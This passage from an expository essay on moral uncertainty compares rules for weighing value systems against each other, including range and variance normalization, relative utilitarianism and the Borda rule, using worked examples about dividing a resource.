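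The running example shows how this fixes the weights. Increasing the diminishing view's share of the resource from 4% to 64% raises its utility from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the linear view's from 0.96 to 0.36. The gain and the loss are both 0.6, so by impartiality the two divisions are equally good. A weighted sum gives them the same total only if the weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to any two people, so everyone's weight must be the same.

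The proof depends mostly on its definition of strength. Someone who believes that the linear view has ten times the stakes can accept that equally strong preferences should cancel out, but deny that these two preferences are equally strong. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is an ethical judgment to treat people as equally capable of well-being, even if they are not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rested on ethical principle rather than scientific proof. They also say that they have not given a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism to make collective decisions.

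Edi Karni's earlier system, from 1998, compares levels of well-being instead. It assumes that two people are equally well off when each has the same chance of getting their own best outcome rather than their own worst. Uzi Segal's 2000 paper, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, presents a system for dividing a bundle of resources. In the running example, giving everything to the linear view produces a total of k, and giving everything to the diminishing view produces a total of 1. If these two dictatorships are equally bad, k must be 1.

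Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, started from the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. But a passage they quote explains that we can tell whose preference between two options is stronger only by looking at how both people compare those options with others. They therefore weakened the axiom, chiefly by dropping the demand that society ignore the intensity of preferences, and proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the resulting set of axioms.

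Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule with simpler axioms. They imagine a planner whose choices reveal how much of one person's chance of getting their best outcome she would give up to raise another's. They assume that this exchange rate has three properties:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for belonging to a minority.
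- Invariance: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the remaining ones.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, these properties make the rate one to one for every pair of people. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a possible description of a planner's choices and don't argue that a planner ought to choose this way. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities by having society average their beliefs and add up their normalized utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions, one taking the best and worst from the available options and the other from all possible options.

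Invariance is the axiom that critics of range normalization have most reason to reject. It requires the scale of a person's utilities to stay the same even if she comes to see a redundant option as nearly perfect instead of nearly worthless. Variance normalization violates the axiom because changing an option's utility changes the variance.

### What happens when only the extremes count

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors test range normalization on a case about another Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. The utilitarian theory's best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives, and its worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

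The absolutist theory classes almost all options as either permitted or forbidden, so lying loses the full range of its scale, or 0.01 after weighting by Sophie's credence. If a happy life and a life of agony are equally far from zero, the utilitarian scale spans 20 billion lives, and saving a family of four is worth only one five-billionth of that range. The weighted loss from lying is then about 50 million times the weighted gain, and Sophie should tell the truth unless the lie would save roughly 200 million people. Even if her credence in absolutism were one in 100 million, the lie would have to save about 200 people.

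Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors find this incredible, and they trace it to how each theory spreads its values. On a two-level theory, any choice between a permitted and a forbidden option has the highest possible stakes. On a theory with rare extremes, nearly all ordinary choices fall within a very small part of the scale, because remote possibilities take up the rest.

Small changes to the running example produce both effects. One change is to replace the diminishing view with an all-or-nothing view, on which any share of at least 99% is worth 1 and any smaller share is worth 0. Giving this view 99% of the resource produces a total of 1.01, while giving everything to the linear view produces 1. The all-or-nothing view therefore gets 99%, although the diminishing view, which is much easier to satisfy, got only 25%.

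We can now restore the diminishing view and add a remote possibility that someone will use the resource in a way that is as bad on the linear view as having all of it is good. On the diminishing view, this is no worse than getting nothing. The linear view's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so normalization halves all its differences. That makes k = 0.5, so the linear view's share falls from 75% to zero and the diminishing view gets everything, even though nobody has proposed using the resource in the bad way.

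### How defenders can respond

A defender can point out that a two-level theory has a large influence on some decisions but little on others. When all of Sophie's options are permitted, the absolutist theory has almost no effect, so the choice depends almost entirely on utilitarianism. Similarly, a voter who gives half the candidates 10 and the other half 0 in a range vote has a large effect on which half wins but none on who wins within it. Whether this is fair depends on how often decisions include both permitted and forbidden options.

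Replacing the absolutist theory with one that distinguishes minor wrongs from grave ones might also help. But even if lying took up only a thousandth of that theory's range, someone with 1% credence in it would still be forbidden to tell a lie that saved fewer than about 200,000 people.

Lockhart's own version of the rule avoids this result in Sophie's case because it takes the best and worst only from the available options. She has two, lying and not lying, and the gap between them is 1 on each theory. Utilitarianism therefore outweighs the other theory by 99 to 1, and she should lie. The drawback is that the more probable theory decides every choice between two options on which the theories disagree, whatever the stakes. A diner who thinks animals probably have no rights should then order the factory-farmed chicken. This version also doesn't prevent the all-or-nothing view from getting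 99% of the resource, because that happened within a single decision.

Range normalization ignores the options in the middle, so its supporters never have to decide how many options there are or how much each should count. This is a clear advantage over variance normalization and the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues concede are very sensitive to how one divides up the options. Listing one course of action as two slightly different ones can change an average, and so change the scale, but it leaves the best and worst where they were.

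### Value systems with no best or worst option

The formula needs a best and a worst option. Karni and Weymark guarantee both by assuming a finite number of outcomes, but many moral theories have no such limits. Under total utilitarianism, adding more happy people always makes the world better, so no world is best.

Imposing a limit makes the formula work, but the result then depends on the limit. In Sophie's case, raising both limits from ten to twenty billion lives doubles the number of people a lie would have to save. As the limits rise further, the value of saving any given number of people shrinks towards zero on the normalized scale, and the theory loses its influence over ordinary decisions. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of variance normalization that it can handle many unbounded theories, provided one can say how much each option counts.

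A fixed amount of resource doesn't always remove the problem. If the diminishing view's utility is the logarithm of its share instead of the square root, each halving of its share is equally bad, and since a share can be halved forever, there is no worst outcome. To apply the formula, someone has to set a minimum share. With a minimum of 1%, the logarithmic view gets about 21% of the resource. With a minimum of one millionth, it gets about 7%, because the worst outcome is now much worse and every other difference is smaller by comparison. As the minimum approaches zero, so does the view's share, even though being left with almost nothing is the worst loss on this view.

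## Equalizing how widely values are spread

Although the logarithmic view has no worst outcome, the logarithm of its share averages −1 if every split of the resource is equally likely, and most splits fall within 1 of that average. Variance normalization sets the scale by this typical distance from the average, not by the distance between the best and worst outcomes. When the logarithmic and linear views share the resource, the logarithmic view gets about 29%, and nobody has to choose a minimum share.

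To apply the rule, take each value system's utility function, subtract its mean over the options, and divide by its standard deviation:

normalized utility of A = [u(A) − mean] / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so equalizing one equalizes the other. Subtracting the mean from each utility before dividing by the standard deviation is only a convenience. It produces z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities in different units.

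The traveller who rates Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1 has z-scores of −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Ratings of 1, 4 and 5 would give the same z-scores. Her rating of Bangkok now affects the whole scale. If she lowered it from 0.75 to 0.5, the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff would grow from 2.35 to 2.45, whereas range normalization would keep it at 1.

### Other measures of spread

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose variance normalization along with two close relatives. They compare all three with range normalization and with the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli had mentioned. Apart from variance and range, the quantities to equalize are:

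- Mean absolute difference: the average gap between two options picked at random.
- Mean deviation from the median: the average distance between an option and the middle-ranked one.
- Mean-to-best gap: the distance from the average option to the best, which was Sepielli's example.
- Worst-to-mean gap: the distance from the worst option to the average, which was Sen's.

In the running example, let every split of the resource be equally likely. The linear view's utility then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289. The diminishing view's utility averages 0.667, with a standard deviation of 0.236. Dividing by the smaller number stretches the diminishing view's utilities more, so k is 0.236/0.289, or about 0.816, and the diminishing view gets 37.5% of the resource. The other rules work the same way:

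| Quantity equalized | Linear view | Diminishing view | k | Share of the diminishing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Standard deviation | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.816 | 37.5% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.8 | 39.1% |
| Mean deviation from the median | 0.25 | 0.195 | 0.781 | 41.0% |
| Mean-to-best gap | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 56.25% |
| Worst-to-mean gap | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 14.1% |

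The diminishing view is easy to please. Half of all splits give it a utility above 0.7, so its average is close to its best outcome and far from its worst. Rules that look at only one side of the average therefore produce the most extreme shares. (Every row but the first also depends on counting all splits equally. A different measure, meaning a different assignment of sizes to the options, would give different shares.)

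### The principle of equal say

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors judge these rules by the principle of equal say, under which two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the person does. The motive is neutrality between theories, so that someone who is nearly certain of any theory should not regularly do things that are terrible according to it.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors illustrate the danger of assuming that two moral theories put the same value on a life. Their example is a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining credence, one in a million, goes to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The assumption seems natural, but it means she may lie only if the lie would save about 10^94 people. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call this conclusion perverse, because the theory she almost completely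 rejects decides whether she may lie in every case she could meet.

They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They agree that it matters when no fact settles the comparison, and when a person decides not to let theories with enormous stakes dominate, whatever the facts are.

### Four shapes of theory

Equal say is vague until someone explains how to measure influence, but some cases give a rough idea of which rules violate it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors consider four shapes that a theory's values can take. With ten options and values from 0 to 1, simple versions would be:

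- Two-level: five options at 1 and five at 0, as on a view that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden.
- Outlier: one option at 1, eight at 0.5 and one at 0, as on a utilitarian theory with very distant upper and lower limits.
- Top-heavy: nine options at 1 and one at 0, as on a theory with a low ceiling on value and a very deep floor.
- Bottom-heavy: one option at 1 and nine at 0.

The rules rescale these theories' utilities by different amounts. The next table gives the distance between each theory's best and worst utilities after normalization, with the two-level theory's distance set to 1.

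| Quantity equalized | Two-level | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Mean deviation from the median | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean-to-best gap | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Worst-to-mean gap | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |

The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, but equalizing the mean-to-best gap gives the top-heavy theory a scale nine times as large as the bottom-heavy one's, and equalizing the worst-to-mean gap does the opposite. The diminishing view is mildly top-heavy, so its share was 56.25% under the mean-to-best rule and 14.1% under the worst-to-mean rule.

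Range normalization avoids this bias but favours the two-level theory. On that theory, 25 of the 45 pairs of options differ by the full range, compared with one pair on the outlier theory. The three remaining rules all correct for this by different amounts, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors admit they have no clear intuition about which amount is right.

In the case of Sophie and the murderer, if Sophie has 1% credence in the absolutist theory, range normalization allows her to lie only to save roughly 200 million people. Suppose that the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and that one option in a million is at each end of the utilitarian theory's range, with the rest close to the middle. Variance normalization then lowers the figure to about 286,000 people, which is still far more than her family.

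The reason is that variance squares each distance from the mean, so even very rare extremes inflate it. For Sophie to be free to save a family of four, the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory would have to be below about 200 lives. Equalizing the mean deviation from the median, which doesn't square distances, lowers the figure much further, to about 400 people. But it also gives the utilitarian theory far more weight when a decision involves an extreme. The full utilitarian range would then count 500,000 times as much as the absolutist one, compared with about 700 times under variance normalization. Anyone who rejects range normalization because of Sophie's case therefore has some reason to consider alternatives to variance normalization too.

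### Influence as distance from indifference

Since cases don't settle the choice, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also give two formal arguments. One measures a theory's influence by the distance between its utility function and the nearest flat one, which rates every option the same. Range normalization can also follow from this measure. They compare equalizing this distance to giving each theory the same amount of credit, which can be spent only on moving away from indifference.

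With two options, A and B, every utility function is a point on a graph, with its value for A on one axis and its value for B on the other. The flat functions, which value A and B equally, form a diagonal line. In one example, a theory rates A at −4 and B at 1, which puts it about 3.5 units from the diagonal. Another theory rates them at 3 and 4, which puts it only about 0.7 units away. To give both theories the same influence, we shrink the first theory's values and stretch the second's until both theories are equally far from the diagonal.

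Each further option adds a dimension to the graph, but the method stays the same. The nearest flat function gives every option the theory's mean value m, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance to it:

distance = √[(u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²]

A theory's distance from indifference is its standard deviation multiplied by √n, where n is the number of options. Theories at equal distances from indifference therefore have equal variances. The proof in the paper leaves out the √n, but this doesn't affect the result because the factor is the same for every theory.

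The proof assumes a finite number of options that all count equally. It also assumes that Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the right way to measure how far apart two utility functions are. If two functions differ by 3 on one option and by 4 on another, the Euclidean distance between them is 5. But we could also add the differences and get 7, or take only the larger and get 4.

If distance is measured by adding the differences, the nearest flat value is the median, and the argument supports equalizing the mean deviation from the median. If distance is the largest difference, the argument leads back to range normalization. With only two options, all three distances give the same scale, because a theory then has only one gap to measure. None of them supports the mean-to-best or worst-to-mean rule, since each distance puts a theory and its mirror image equally far from indifference.

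Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue for Euclidean distance because it is the only distance in its family that treats all directions in the space alike. They concede that this preference may be a matter of mathematical taste, and that the argument alone does not establish variance normalization.

A theorem from voting theory might seem to offer more support for variance normalization. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) look for a natural way to measure the distance between two people's preferences over lotteries. They require that relabelling the options leave all distances unchanged, and that the shortest path between two people's preferences preserve whatever they agree on. For example, if Betty gradually wins Alice over by the shortest route, Alice never gives up a judgment they shared at the start. With four or more options, only one distance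 measure meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. Calculating it involves giving each utility function a mean of 0 and a sum of squares of 1, which is the same as variance normalization except for the unit.

But the theorem does not show that this distance measures influence. It covers only smooth distances called Riemannian, which excludes both rivals from the start. It also leaves out the flat function, the point from which Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues measure. Durand and colleagues themselves warn against using the rescaled numbers to compare people. In their example, replacing one candidate with another raises one voter's number by 0.71 and lowers another's by 0.35, and they deny that anyone can weigh that gain against that loss.

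### Influence as the power to change a decision

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Credences aren't votes, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors ask what happens when a person's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount p, given complete uncertainty about what the rest of that person's credence favours.

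Suppose A scores g higher than B on one theory's normalized scale, while B is slightly ahead in the combined total for all theories. Raising credence in that theory by a small amount p moves the total towards A by about p × g, so it changes the decision only if B's lead is smaller than that. If all small leads are about equally likely, a theory with twice the gap between A and B has twice the chance of changing the result. Averaged over all pairs of options, a theory's chance of changing a decision is proportional to the mean absolute difference between its values. Giving theories equal voting power in this sense therefore means equalizing their mean absolute differences.

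But a theory's influence also seems to depend on which decisions it changes. Under utilitarianism, changing whether a million people die matters far more than changing whether someone feels a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues multiply the chance of changing each decision by the gain from changing it. The chance is proportional to g, the gap in value between the two options, and the gain is g itself, so the product is proportional to g². The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so theories gain equally from a small rise in credence only if their variances are equal. MacAskill and colleagues find this argument more compelling than the one from distance.

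Both versions of the proof rely on assumptions about what the person doesn't know. She must have no advance information about which option the other theories will favour, and the size of B's lead must vary smoothly, so that very small leads have some chance of occurring. Knowing that one option is present in a decision must also not help her predict which others will be.

The version that leads to variance must also assume that gains are measured on the same scale used to make decisions. The paper says that this does not sound like a strong constraint, but it has a large effect. If we instead measured each view's gains as a fraction of its range and kept the rest of the argument, k in the running example would be 0.667, and the diminishing view would get 56.25% of the resource instead of 37.5%. Using two scales at once is awkward, which is a fair reason to reject this alternative, but the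 proof uses no fact about influence that rules it out.

The argument for variance assumes that people don't know which value systems theirs will have to share with. If holders of the linear and diminishing views know they are sharing with each other, the condition of equal gains holds for every k above 0.5. At the division with the largest total, moving a little of the resource reduces one view's normalized utility by as much as it raises the other's, so a small increase in weight benefits either view equally, whatever the scale. The condition picks out variance only when we average over many possible opponents. The argument is therefore better suited to a general rule, adopted before anyone knows which value systems will have to share, than to a settlement between two known parties.

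Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively favour variance normalization because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. The choice matters less than it might, since the diminishing view's share ranges only from 25% to 41% across all the rules that either argument yields under the alternative assumptions.

### Terrible options and irrelevant details

In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney accepts that variance normalization has some uniquely attractive properties but doubts that they are enough. He imagines ten theories and ten options, with every theory ranking the same option last. On five of the theories, this option falls about ten times as far short of the best option as the second-worst option does. On the other five, it is an abomination that falls about ten billion times as far short.

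The terrible option, which nobody is going to choose, raises the standard deviation of the five harsher theories so much that their views about the nine reasonable options count roughly a billionth as much as the milder theories' views. Range normalization has the same effect. Tarsney thinks the objection is much weaker if the scale is based on all possible options rather than only the available ones, but then a theory is more likely to have no defined variance.

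If a theory puts no limit on how valuable an option can be, whether its variance is finite depends on how rare its extreme options are. Suppose there are infinitely many options, with sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a theory values them at 1, 2, 3 and so on, its variance is 2. If it values them at 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, its mean is 3 but its variance is infinite, and dividing by it would leave the theory with no influence. The mean absolute difference and the mean deviation from the median are still finite, so rules that divide by either of them would work.

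*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a researcher who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. Its author finds normalizing by the mean-to-best gap most appealing, because an agent with a single goal tries to get from a random result to the best one, and the worst possible result plays no part in that. Range normalization nevertheless had the best formal properties.

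The essay's main objection to variance, which also applies to the mean absolute difference, concerns irrelevant information. For example, a committee might have to decide whether to build a park and whether to build a road. Only the park decision matters under one value system, and only the road decision matters under another. Each assigns 1 to its preferred answer and 0 to the other. Before deciding about the park, the committee will see a document in either blue or black ink, with equal probability. The colour doesn't matter under either value system, but the committee could now plan to build the park if the ink is blue and not if it is black.

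Such mixed plans have an expected value of 0.5 for the value system that cares about the park. If all plans count equally, adding the mixed ones reduces the standard deviation of that system's utilities from 0.5 to about 0.35, so variance normalization scales them up by 41% relative to those of the other value system. The highest, lowest and mean utilities stay the same, so range normalization and the two rules based on a gap from the mean leave the scale unchanged.

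## Counting only rankings: the Borda rule

Range and variance normalization both start from a utility function, so they can't be applied to a value system that only ranks options. Kant's ethics may be one. As MacAskill and colleagues read Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. We can't use gambles to compare the gaps either, because Kant's ethics violates the continuity condition.

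In his thesis, MacAskill adds other examples. A theory that judges acts by their actual consequences doesn't rank gambles. Theories about virtue or the agent's intentions are even less likely to rank them. A theory that closely follows common-sense intuition may rank gambles the way many people do in Allais's example, which violates the independence condition.

The Borda rule needs only an order. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century, and MacAskill and his co-authors recommend it for people who are unsure between theories that only rank. Each value system gives each option a score:

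Borda score of A = measure of the options that rank below A − measure of the options that rank above A

The measure is the size of a set of options, where the full set has size 1. When the list is short and the options count equally, we can just count them. To decide, we multiply each value system's scores by its weight, add up the weighted scores for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

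Subtracting the number of options ranked above A makes a difference only when there are ties. If a theory ranks A and B equally and C below them, the scores are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero, as scores do for a theory without ties. If we counted only the options below, the scores would add up to 2 for this theory and 3 for one without ties, so this theory would have less influence just because it ranks two options equally.

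### A judge and a crowd

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside that wants a conviction will riot, and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, the retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34% credence in a version of common-sense morality that ranks the retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, the retrial second and conviction last.

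As there are no ties, we can use the simpler score, which is the number of options below:

| Option | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality | Deontology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convict | 35 × 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| B: retrial | 35 × 1 | 34 × 2 | 31 × 1 | 134 |
| C: acquit | 0 | 34 × 1 | 31 × 2 | 96 |

The retrial wins easily. (The full scores are −60, 68 and −8, which put the options in the same order.)

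Some philosophers think Julia should follow the theory she has most credence in, and others think she should choose the option most likely to be best. Under both rules, she should convict, because utilitarianism leads by one percentage point. But rules based only on the top of each ranking don't account for the fact that she is 65% sure that conviction is the worst option and certain that the retrial is at least second best.

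### Why not compare options in pairs?

The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, proposed instead that an option should win if it beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In Julia's case his method also selects the retrial, which beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. Many voting theorists prefer methods of this kind to Borda's, so MacAskill and colleagues need a further reason to prefer the Borda rule.

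Updating consistency is a condition on how a rule responds when a person's credences change. Suppose a rule favours A over B, and so does a particular theory. If the person becomes more confident in that theory, and proportionally less confident in all the others, the condition requires that the rule not switch to favouring B over A.

Their counterexample to pairwise methods is about Jane, a military commander who has to bring aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C), or go in heavily armed (D). She divides her credence between five theories, and then hears new arguments for the last of them:

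| Theory | Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers' deaths | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Strict non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

No option beats all the others, either before or after the change. A beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while B loses to A. Pairwise methods therefore need a way to break the circle. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. The next table compares it with the Borda rule, using the average number of options that rank below each option:

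| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5 points | 50 points | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| B | 37.5 points | 10 points | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| C | 50 points | 20 points | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| D | 25 points | 40 points | 1.50 | 1.60 |

Under Simpson–Kramer, Jane should have chosen D but should now choose B, even though the only theory that gained credence ranks D above B. That theory also ranks C above D and B above A, so the extra credence made D's worst defeat larger and B's worst defeat smaller. Its ranking of D above B had no effect because the result depends only on each option's worst defeat.

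As credence in strict non-consequentialism rises, the Borda rule switches from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. The rule can't switch to an option the theory ranks lower, because one option's lead over another is a sum of terms, one for each theory, and more credence in a theory that prefers the first option makes a positive term larger relative to the rest. The same is true of any rule that adds up weighted scores, including range and variance normalization as long as the scale stays fixed.

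A more sophisticated pairwise method would not help. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that any method that always elects an option that beats all the others, when there is one, violates the equivalent condition for voters in some elections. In those elections, a voter can get a result she ranks lower than the one she would have got by staying home.

Voting theorists also value pairwise methods because these methods leave little room for insincere voting. This advantage doesn't help Jane, because moral theories can't misreport their rankings, but it could matter when the parties sharing a resource can misreport theirs.

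### Young's axioms

Many rules besides Borda's add up scores. One could give 1 point for first place and nothing for any other, or 10 points for first place, 3 for second and 0 for third. In 1974, the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, her favourite wins.
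- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each choose on their own and have some winners in common, those common winners are exactly the ones that the combined group chooses.
- Cancellation: if, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer the one as prefer the other, all the options tie.

Consistency leads to rules that add up scores, and cancellation determines what the scores are. Suppose one voter has the ranking A, B, C and another has C, B, A. They split evenly on every pair of options, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. If first, second and third place are worth p, q and r points, A and C each receive p + r, and B receives 2q. These totals are equal only if q is halfway between p and r, so the steps between places must be the same size, as in the Borda rule.

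One objection is that B should win because it's nobody's worst option. MacAskill and colleagues treat this objection as risk aversion. They think a person should be neutral about risk when she can calculate expected choice-worthiness, and see no reason for her to be more cautious when she has only rankings. This defence will appeal less to several parties who share a resource, because they may want a compromise for its own sake.

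A newer derivation starts from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that Dhillon and Mertens weakened to derive relative utilitarianism. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how intense people's preferences are. He relaxes it just enough to let intensity count, and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies both the weaker condition and several others that nearly all voting rules meet. Although the Borda rule uses only rankings, it reflects intensity through position, since an option several places above another counts as better by a wider margin than one directly above it.

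### What the scores leave out

Position is a poor guide to intensity when value systems do have something to report about the size of the gaps. The example that showed how range normalization finds a compromise makes this clear. Two theories have equal credence, and the Borda scores are in the right-hand columns:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Borda score, Theory 1 | Borda score, Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
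| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −2 | 2 |

B is nearly the best option on both theories, and range normalization chooses it, but under the Borda rule all three options tie. If B's values were 1 and 10 instead of 9 and 90, it would be nearly the worst option on both theories, yet the Borda scores would be the same. A small change in credence also breaks the tie. With 51% credence in Theory 1, the totals are 0.04, 0 and −0.04, so A wins, although it is worth only a little more than B on Theory 1 and is the worst option on Theory 2.

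The case for B doesn't require comparing intensity across value systems. A defender of the Borda rule can argue that intensity shouldn't count if nobody can make that comparison, since the numbers seem to give a false impression of precision if there is no fact about whether a gap of 1 on Theory 1 is larger than a gap of 10 on Theory 2. But on Theory 1, the step from B to A is a ninth of the step from C to B. The Borda rule discards this ratio, which is a fact about Theory 1 alone, along with the comparisons that really are impossible.

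Losing this information can make things worse on every theory at once. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories and faces three proposals in a row. Each proposal is a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 3 on the third, with a different theory losing each time. If she applies the Borda rule to each proposal separately, she accepts all three, by two theories to one. But the total on each theory is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so rejecting all three would have been better on every theory.

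Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that sequences of choices cause this kind of trouble for any approach that avoids comparing value between theories, including variance normalization. In the example above, variance normalization also leads to accepting every proposal if its scale comes only from the two options at hand, because it makes the gap between them equal on all three theories. However, the example requires theories that can weigh a loss of 3 against two gains of 1, so it is a stronger argument against using the Borda rule for such theories than for theories that only rank options.

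The Borda rule adds something that the rankings don't contain. If Kant's ethics gives no meaning to the size of the gap between murder and lying, it is odd to assign that gap a size by counting the options in between. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, says that using rank to infer intensity has "severe reliability issues". MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scores measure choice-worthiness on theories that only rank options. They offer the scores as a way to reach a decision, so the rule has to be judged on whether its decisions are reasonable.

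### Mixing rankings with utilities

MacAskill and colleagues therefore use Borda scores only for theories that provide a ranking without utilities. Someone who also has credence in theories with utilities needs a way to combine the two kinds of information.

It seems natural to work in stages, first combining the theories that share a common scale and then setting the result against the others by rank. An example shows why this fails. Theory 1, with credence 4/9, only ranks A over B over C. Theories 2 and 3 share a scale:

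| Option | Theory 2 (credence 2/9) | Theory 3 (credence 3/9) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

Theories 2 and 3 together favour C, then B, then A. This combined ranking has a weight of 5/9 against Theory 1's 4/9, so C wins. But if the person gives up Theory 2 and divides its credence between Theories 1 and 3 in proportion to their existing credences, Theory 1 has 4/7 and A wins. Her credence in Theory 2 therefore prevented A from winning, even though Theory 2 ranks A first.

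The problem is that Theories 2 and 3 nearly cancel out, but the combined ranking keeps their full weight. MacAskill and his co-authors tentatively propose a single step instead. They would rescale the Borda scores of each theory that only ranks options so that their variance equals the variance of the utilities on each common scale, then add everything up. In the example, this makes the gaps between the options the same size on all three theories. Theories with a total credence of 6/9 favor A, against 3/9 for C, and A wins whether or not Theory 2 is included.

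Some moral outlooks don't even provide a ranking. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which require some acts and forbid others but don't rank them. Turning them into a two-level ranking, with every permitted act above every forbidden one, would treat all violations as equally bad, which someone who accepts the commandments need not believe.

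### Dividing a resource by rank

The linear view and the diminishing view both rank a larger share above a smaller one, so they provide the same kind of ranking. The Borda rule therefore treats them alike, and the square root that shaped the division under every other rule has no effect.

Let every split be equally likely, as in the calculations for variance normalization. For a party with share s, a fraction s of all splits is worse and a fraction 1 − s is better, so its score is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. If the parties have weights v and w, and the first gets x, the total is

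v(2x − 1) + w(1 − 2x) = (v − w)(2x − 1)

With equal weights, this total is zero for every x, so every split ties. Changing the measure wouldn't help, because any split that is better for one party is worse for the other, and cancellation then requires a tie. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the total is 0.02(2x − 1), which is largest when x = 1. The party with more weight therefore gets the whole resource, even if it holds the diminishing view and would get half the utility from a quarter of the resource.

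A third party changes this. We can draw the possible splits between three parties as the points of a triangle, with each corner giving everything to one of them. The splits that give a party more than s form a smaller triangle at its corner, with sides 1 − s times as long and an area (1 − s)² times as large. The measure above the party's share is therefore (1 − s)², and the measure below it is 1 − (1 − s)², which makes its score

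1 − 2(1 − s)²

A party's score is −1 if it gets nothing, 0.5 if it gets half the resource and 1 if it gets all of it. The score rises at the rate 4(1 − s), where s is the party's share. The rate falls as the share grows because fewer splits would give the party more.

The best division equalizes weight × (1 − s) for all parties that receive something, so 1 − s is inversely proportional to weight. The three shares add up to 1, which means that the three values of 1 − s add up to 2. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the inverses are 2, 3.33 and 5, with a sum of 10.33. Multiplying each by 2/10.33 gives 0.387, 0.645 and 0.968, and subtracting these from 1 gives the shares in the second row:

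| Weights | Shares |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 61.3%, 35.5%, 3.2% |
| 50, 32, 18 | 61.0%, 39.0%, 0% |
| 51, 49, 0 | 51%, 49%, 0% |

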